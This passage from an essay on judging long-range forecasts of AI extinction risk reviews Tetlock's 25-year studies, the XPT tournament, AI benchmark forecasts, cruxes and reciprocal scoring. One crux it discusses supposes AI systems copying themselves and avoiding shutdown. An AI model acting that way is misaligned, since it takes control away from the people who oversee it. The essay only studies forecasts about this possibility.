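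Muehlhauser also searched for older forecasts and commissioned a study of them. Many were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it isn't clear whether a program that does well only on IQ tests would count. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, and the researchers found figures for some years but not for 2000.

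Even the clear forecasts rarely came with probabilities. In 1972, one forecaster predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370, but we can't judge his calibration without knowing whether he was 55% or 95% sure. Muehlhauser concluded that he could learn little from the old record, not that long-range forecasting fails.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

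Tetlock's remaining 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, each for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through force, negotiation or secession. Fifteen participants specialized in nuclear weapons, nine specialized in border disputes, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

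The Brier score can be split into parts, including calibration error and discrimination. In the table, calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Higher discrimination is better.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
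| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

A calibration error of 0.002 means a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points between the probabilities people gave and how often the events happened. By this measure, everyone was well calibrated on both subjects.

The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came almost entirely from better discrimination between countries that went nuclear and countries that did not. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave the first group an average probability of 72% and the second 9%, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

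On borders, the specialists had no advantage, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with each extra year. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics that breaks up a state. If they are right, a long-range forecaster of AI needs to know which of the two AI resembles. Forecasting computing power may be more like forecasting the engineering of a bomb, but forecasting how governments and companies will handle a dangerous system looks more like forecasting the breakup of a state.

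This is the best evidence so far that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but it rests on very few events. The specialists made 75 forecasts about countries that went nuclear within the forecast period, all of them about India, Pakistan or North Korea. The statistical test in which the specialists did better treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, even though six of them are about Pakistan.

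Low base rates also make the scores look better than they are. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. Across all horizons, someone who always said 0% would have had a Brier score of 0.08 on the nuclear questions and 0.15 on the border questions. The forecasters beat both scores, but their 0.09 on borders is less impressive than it would be on questions with even odds.

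For extinction, the study's worst limitation is its answer scale, which went up in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock told participants to round down to zero any probability that seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The XPT medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, would both have been rounded to zero on that scale. The study therefore can't show whether people are calibrated at the low probabilities that most of the argument about extinction concerns.

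Tetlock had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, since nobody could name the US president 25 years ahead. He and his co-authors attributed whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". That explanation gives the specialists slightly too little credit, because they kept their lead even on the hard cases alone, such as the three new nuclear powers and Iran. Picking out those three countries went beyond the excruciatingly obvious, so the study weakens what Tetlock wrote in 2015, at least for one subject.

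### The chance of nuclear war

The 1997 group also forecast an event much more like AI extinction. They gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Nobody had done so since 1945.

| Horizon | Specialists' average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

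No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. This is weak evidence of skill, because the gap between the 25-year forecasts could easily be chance (p = 0.16). If we treat the two averages as rival forecasts, 25 years without a nuclear war favour the specialists by a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 (0.89 divided by 0.82).

A single war would have reversed the ranking, as Tetlock and colleagues found when they recalculated the scores. If a war had happened before 2007, the specialists would have done worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. If it had happened between 2007 and 2022, they would have done slightly worse, at 0.40 against 0.37. As in Sempere's imaginary world, the group that gives an event the lower probability scores better until the event happens. The superforecasters are that group on AI extinction.

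Tetlock and colleagues write that nobody will ever know whether the true risk of nuclear war in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had about a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 25 years, so it would not have needed extraordinary luck.

The two groups' forecasts nearly agree at 50 and 100 years, so their records don't help anyone choose between them for those dates. Given that there was no nuclear war by 2022, the specialists' average forecasts imply a 20% chance of one between then and 2047, and the other group's imply 15%. The difference may be noise, but the specialists, who have the better record, were if anything more worried about the period we are now in.

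Tetlock has remained cautious about forecasting existential risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies are hard to find. In the 25-year study, he and his co-authors wrote that optimists can argue that giving top forecasters no extra weight assumes their past record has lost all its value, while sceptics worry about false reassurance. At a conference in June 2026, Tetlock said that AI forecasters may soon be "very close to, or beyond, the best humans" (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting?*, 2026).

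### What the XPT has shown so far

The XPT's organisers asked the same people for near-term and distant forecasts, partly to find out whether those who are more accurate in the near term are also more accurate in the long term. Over four stages from June to October 2022, participants made forecasts, worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

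Few participants changed their minds, and the AI experts' final median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts were not a representative sample. According to figures in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common among effective altruists. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

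Several of the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 were about AI. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
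| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect language models improving faster than either group expected. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If getting one forecast right guaranteed getting the rest right, the four together would be worth no more than a single test, a factor of between two and four. The real value is somewhere in between, but nobody has measured the correlation well enough to say where.

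The experts also had no lead outside AI. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The AI and climate experts were different people, but if experts generally tend to expect fast technical change, that would explain both results without any special insight into AI.

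Individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The institute points out that the questions favored these methods, because many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

Participants who had done well on the 38 questions held much the same views about long-term risks as those who had done badly, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-run skill may have nothing to do with judging extinction risk, or 38 questions, several of them closely related, may measure skill too roughly to reveal a connection.

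Even if the experts do understand AI progress better, most of the disagreement about extinction would remain. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100, and the five AI experts who answered gave 87%. If AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, the medians imply that the chance of extinction, given AGI, is about 0.5% for superforecasters and 3.4% for the experts. The experts' figure is about seven times the superforecasters', compared with eight times without conditioning on AGI. Dividing medians is crude, but it suggests that the two groups mostly disagree about what happens once AGI exists, which results on a mathematics test can't settle. The XPT report also found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI.

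### Other AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. Open Philanthropy (2023), in an analysis of AI questions it had commissioned on Metaculus, cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. Rethink Priorities scored the milestones from a 2016 survey of AI experts and got a Brier score of 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The author doubted that accuracy on these milestones says much about accuracy on later ones.

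More recent surprises have mostly gone the other way. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the proof that Mowshowitz described came in November 2026, little more than a year after the survey. As a forecast for 2040, 60% was reasonable, and it gets a Brier score of 0.16 if the proof meets the question's terms. The surprise is how early the proof came, because 60% spread evenly over the years to 2040 gives only about 5% by November 2026.

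In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best system at the start of the survey managed tasks of 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by December, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so the public's forecast was already too low.

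Forecasters who expect very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same team, compared the scenario with events and found that the world was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. That is quite close for such a dramatic scenario, though its early part is also the easiest to get right.

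Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the largest of these newer checks, compares the median forecasts of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, with what happened in 2025. The forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the result was 80.9%. On a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

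Three-quarters of these people gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. The gap between their good benchmark forecasts and the superforecasters' poor ones doesn't show that the worried side knows more, because the survey respondents forecast one year ahead from recent scores, while the XPT participants forecast up to three years ahead, before the release of ChatGPT. In a fairer comparison, within the survey, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between those who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later.

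## What can stand in for outcomes that are decades away or will never be scored?

Accuracy on near-term questions has not yet shown whose view of AI extinction deserves more trust, and nobody will ever score the extinction forecasts. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing outcomes. Some test whether part of a forecast is true, while others test only whether forecasters are honest, give consistent numbers, or agree with each other.

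### Early indicators

In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* (2019), Tetlock proposes tying a distant question to a cluster of nearer ones, a method he calls Bayesian question clustering. Experts suggest events that should be more likely in the next few years if the world is heading towards a given scenario. They give each event a likelihood ratio, and anyone can then update the scenario's probability as the events happen or fail to happen.

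One scenario was widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025. The experts gave a ratio of 2.5 to the humanoid robot Atlas completing an Army land navigation course untethered by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned combat aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by the same year.

Suppose the scenario starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If Atlas finishes the course, the odds become 2.5 to 9, or about 22%. If the aircraft also wins its dogfight, they become 5 to 9, or about 36%. The last step treats the two events as independent, but better AI software would help with both, so 36% is probably too high.

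In August 2020 an AI pilot beat a US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That fits the second indicator, unless "by 2020" meant before the year began. Atlas appears never to have completed the Army course. By the end of 2025, Russia and Ukraine were fighting with huge numbers of drones, but people still steered most of them. On a strict reading the scenario did not come true, though "widespread" and "autonomous" are open to interpretation.

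The dogfight alone raises the probability from 10% to 18%. Experts need to state both of Atlas's chances of success, because their ratio of 2.5 doesn't determine how far its failure should lower the probability again. If they gave Atlas a 50% chance in a world heading for robotic warfare and 20% otherwise, its failure lowers the probability to about 12%. If they gave it 5% and 2%, the ratio is the same, but the probability stays just under 18% because failure was likely either way.

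Indicators also reflect the technology experts have in mind when they choose them. Another of Tetlock's clusters was about AI disrupting white-collar work by 2040 or 2050. Its indicators included a win over the world Go champion in 2016, IBM's Watson outperforming the best medical diagnosticians in 2018, and the automation of half of American accounting jobs by 2020. In 2019, Tetlock looked at the list and thought this disruption was coming more slowly than some people had expected. But Watson's difficulties were little evidence of how language models would progress, and their rapid progress later surprised the XPT's participants.

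Outcomes can show whether the experts were right about the indicators, but not whether they chose the right ratios. Tetlock said the ratios come from the experts and that he could not vouch for them. He thinks experts are better at coming up with questions than at answering them. Someone could check the ratios by scoring many clusters whose scenarios have come due, but not for extinction. An expert who already fears AI can give every new capability a high ratio, a sceptic can give them all ratios near 1, and both will feel that events have confirmed their view.

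### Questions that might change people's minds

Another approach is to ask the two sides in a dispute what would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

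Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers were expected to change a person's forecast the most. These questions would usually resolve by 2030. To judge a crux, a participant needs to estimate the chance that the event happens, the chance of catastrophe if it does, and the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and gives the crux event a 20% chance. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, these figures have to average 25%, so her expected net change is zero, but she can expect to move by an average of about 7.5 percentage points in one direction or the other. A sceptic who starts at 1%, and would go to 3.37% or 0.41%, can expect to move by about 0.9 points.

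The institute compared the value of such questions with that of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. On the log score, the concerned participant's crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle, and the sceptic's about 9%. At least half of each group had a crux worth 5% to 10% or more.

However, the two sides would mostly change their forecasts in response to different questions. The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and about AI systems visibly seeking power. One of the few strong cruxes for both was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage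 points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

The discussions changed the forecasts little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention AI risk had started getting from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the small change, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

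Much of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Results in 2030 are unlikely to settle whether the dangerous period comes this century or several centuries later.

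Cruxes test some beliefs against the truth, and people have to say in advance what would count against those beliefs. But they may not update as planned. Tetlock and colleagues suggest having people publicly stake their reputations on doing so, with outside reviewers marking down anyone who makes excuses. This would discourage evasion, though someone who updates as promised can still update by the wrong amount. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since peers who change their minds have probably learned something, but it measures agreement more than truth.

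Scientists who set up joint studies with their opponents don't often win each other over either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had tried it. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Cruxes still depend on an outcome by 2030. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without using any outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. Because the other group is also skilled and working on the same question, a forecaster's best guess at its median should be the most accurate forecast they can make of the event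 itself.

In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The designers rule out the lazy answers by assuming that one forecaster always does the work, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, which leaves 500 million as the only winning answer.

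This gives the forecasters a reason to work hard, but it doesn't show that 500 million is right. Forecasters whose models all contain the same mistake still collect the prize. The designers' more formal version assumes that each forecaster's information equals the truth plus a random error, and that these errors average out to zero. If everyone's information is too low by the same amount, the other group's median will also be too low, and a forecaster who corrects the mistake earns a smaller prize.

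The designers tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases. The designers paid one group bonuses for accuracy and another group bonuses for matching a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that nobody would score their answers. The group paid to match the panel was about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group paid to match the panel did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

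This is good evidence that the incentive works when the panel knows the subject. The superforecasters had plenty of recent data on these questions and were more accurate on the main measure than any of the three groups, but nobody has shown that they know as much about extinction.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid-19 policies would save. The teams did not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies in much the same order (the rank correlation was 0.83 for deaths in 2020). Some of the rankings agreed with later research. For example, the teams expected little from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a European study also found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single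 policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

The teams also forecast the total number of deaths without any new policy, and here there was an outcome to compare.

| Year | Pooled median forecast | Reported US deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | about 110,000 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

Two teams that agreed closely about the policies badly underestimated the epidemic, and the scoring method alone could not have revealed this. Forecasters with ordinary accuracy bonuses might have done no better in August 2020. The method also doesn't guarantee honesty. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes not reported their exact beliefs, though the differences were small on average.

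In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results but doubt that they carry over to forecasts of human extinction from AI. They argue that the method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt the first condition because there is so little evidence to find. The second may no longer hold because of the XPT, since anyone predicting a panel's forecast of this risk can now start from the XPT's published medians and adjust them slightly. Forecasts would then converge without forecasters learning anything about the risk.

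The designers anticipated some of these problems. They recommend anonymous teams to prevent collusion, and separate prizes for good reasoning to discourage laziness. Someone with rare information might leave it out, expecting that the other team won't have it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the information, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. The designers also argue that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so nobody should expect them to share a bias on this one.

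That last answer is the weakest, because it assumes that accuracy on short-run questions carries over to questions about extinction, and the XPT has shown no such link so far. The designers' other remedies would reduce the incentive to copy a published median, but they can't supply missing evidence. In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledged that the gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years, but argued that even these would be very valuable given the number of lives at stake.

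The XPT paid bonuses partly for predicting other participants' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who predicted these best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction for every source of risk. They may have been better forecasters in general, but people also find it easier to predict views close to their own, so the result is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right.

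Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a better-informed forecaster in place of the outcome. People report their probabilities one after another, and after each report the market may close at random. The market then pays all but a few participants according to how close they came to the final forecast. If that forecast is 20%, a report of 20% scores −0.50 and a report of 50% scores −0.69, which are the expected log scores if the true probability were 20%. The last forecaster has seen the earlier reports and so should know more than the others, but on AI extinction that extra knowledge might be mainly other people's opinions.

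### Consistency over time

A forecaster can check one thing without outcomes or other forecasters, which is whether her probabilities for different periods fit together. If an event has the same chance f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% yearly risk compounds to 63.4% over a century. Adding the yearly risks instead gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%.

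Tetlock and colleagues checked how well the forecasters in their 25-year study followed this rule by calculating what each person's five-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years. Someone who gave 20%, 50% and 80% for 5, 10 and 25 years should have given 20%, 36% and 67%. The forecasts differed from the rule's values by 8 percentage points on average, and by 10 points from the values people would have given if they had added up the risks. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who were also the more accurate group on nuclear weapons, came closest to the rule.

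The study's coarse answer scale makes this test less reliable for low probabilities. A 4% chance over five years implies 8% over ten and 18% over 25, and these round to 0%, 10% and 20%. A forecaster who gave those answers would be consistent, even though under the rule a probability that starts at zero has to stay at zero.

The same rule can be applied to the study's forecasts of nuclear war. The "implied" columns in the table are calculated from each group's average ten-year forecast, assuming a constant yearly risk.

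| Horizon | Specialists' forecast | Implied | Others' forecast | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages fit a constant risk surprisingly well, while the other group's rise far too slowly to fit one. Each person in the other group may still have been consistent. If half of them had put the risk over ten years at 26% and half at 0%, and all had assumed a constant risk, their average for a century would be only 48%. They may also have expected the danger to decline.

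Similarly, a forecaster can consistently give AI extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and 12% by 2100 if she expects nearly all the danger to come in the next ten years. Strictly, the probability for a longer period only has to be at least as high as for a shorter one. The formula is still useful, because a forecaster who departs from it this way has to explain why she expects the risk to fall so sharply.

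Forecasts can fit the formula and still all be wrong, as coherent credences in general can. One forecaster might put the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and 63.4% over a century, and another at 0.001% a year and 0.1% over a century. Both fit the formula, though their yearly figures differ by a factor of a thousand.
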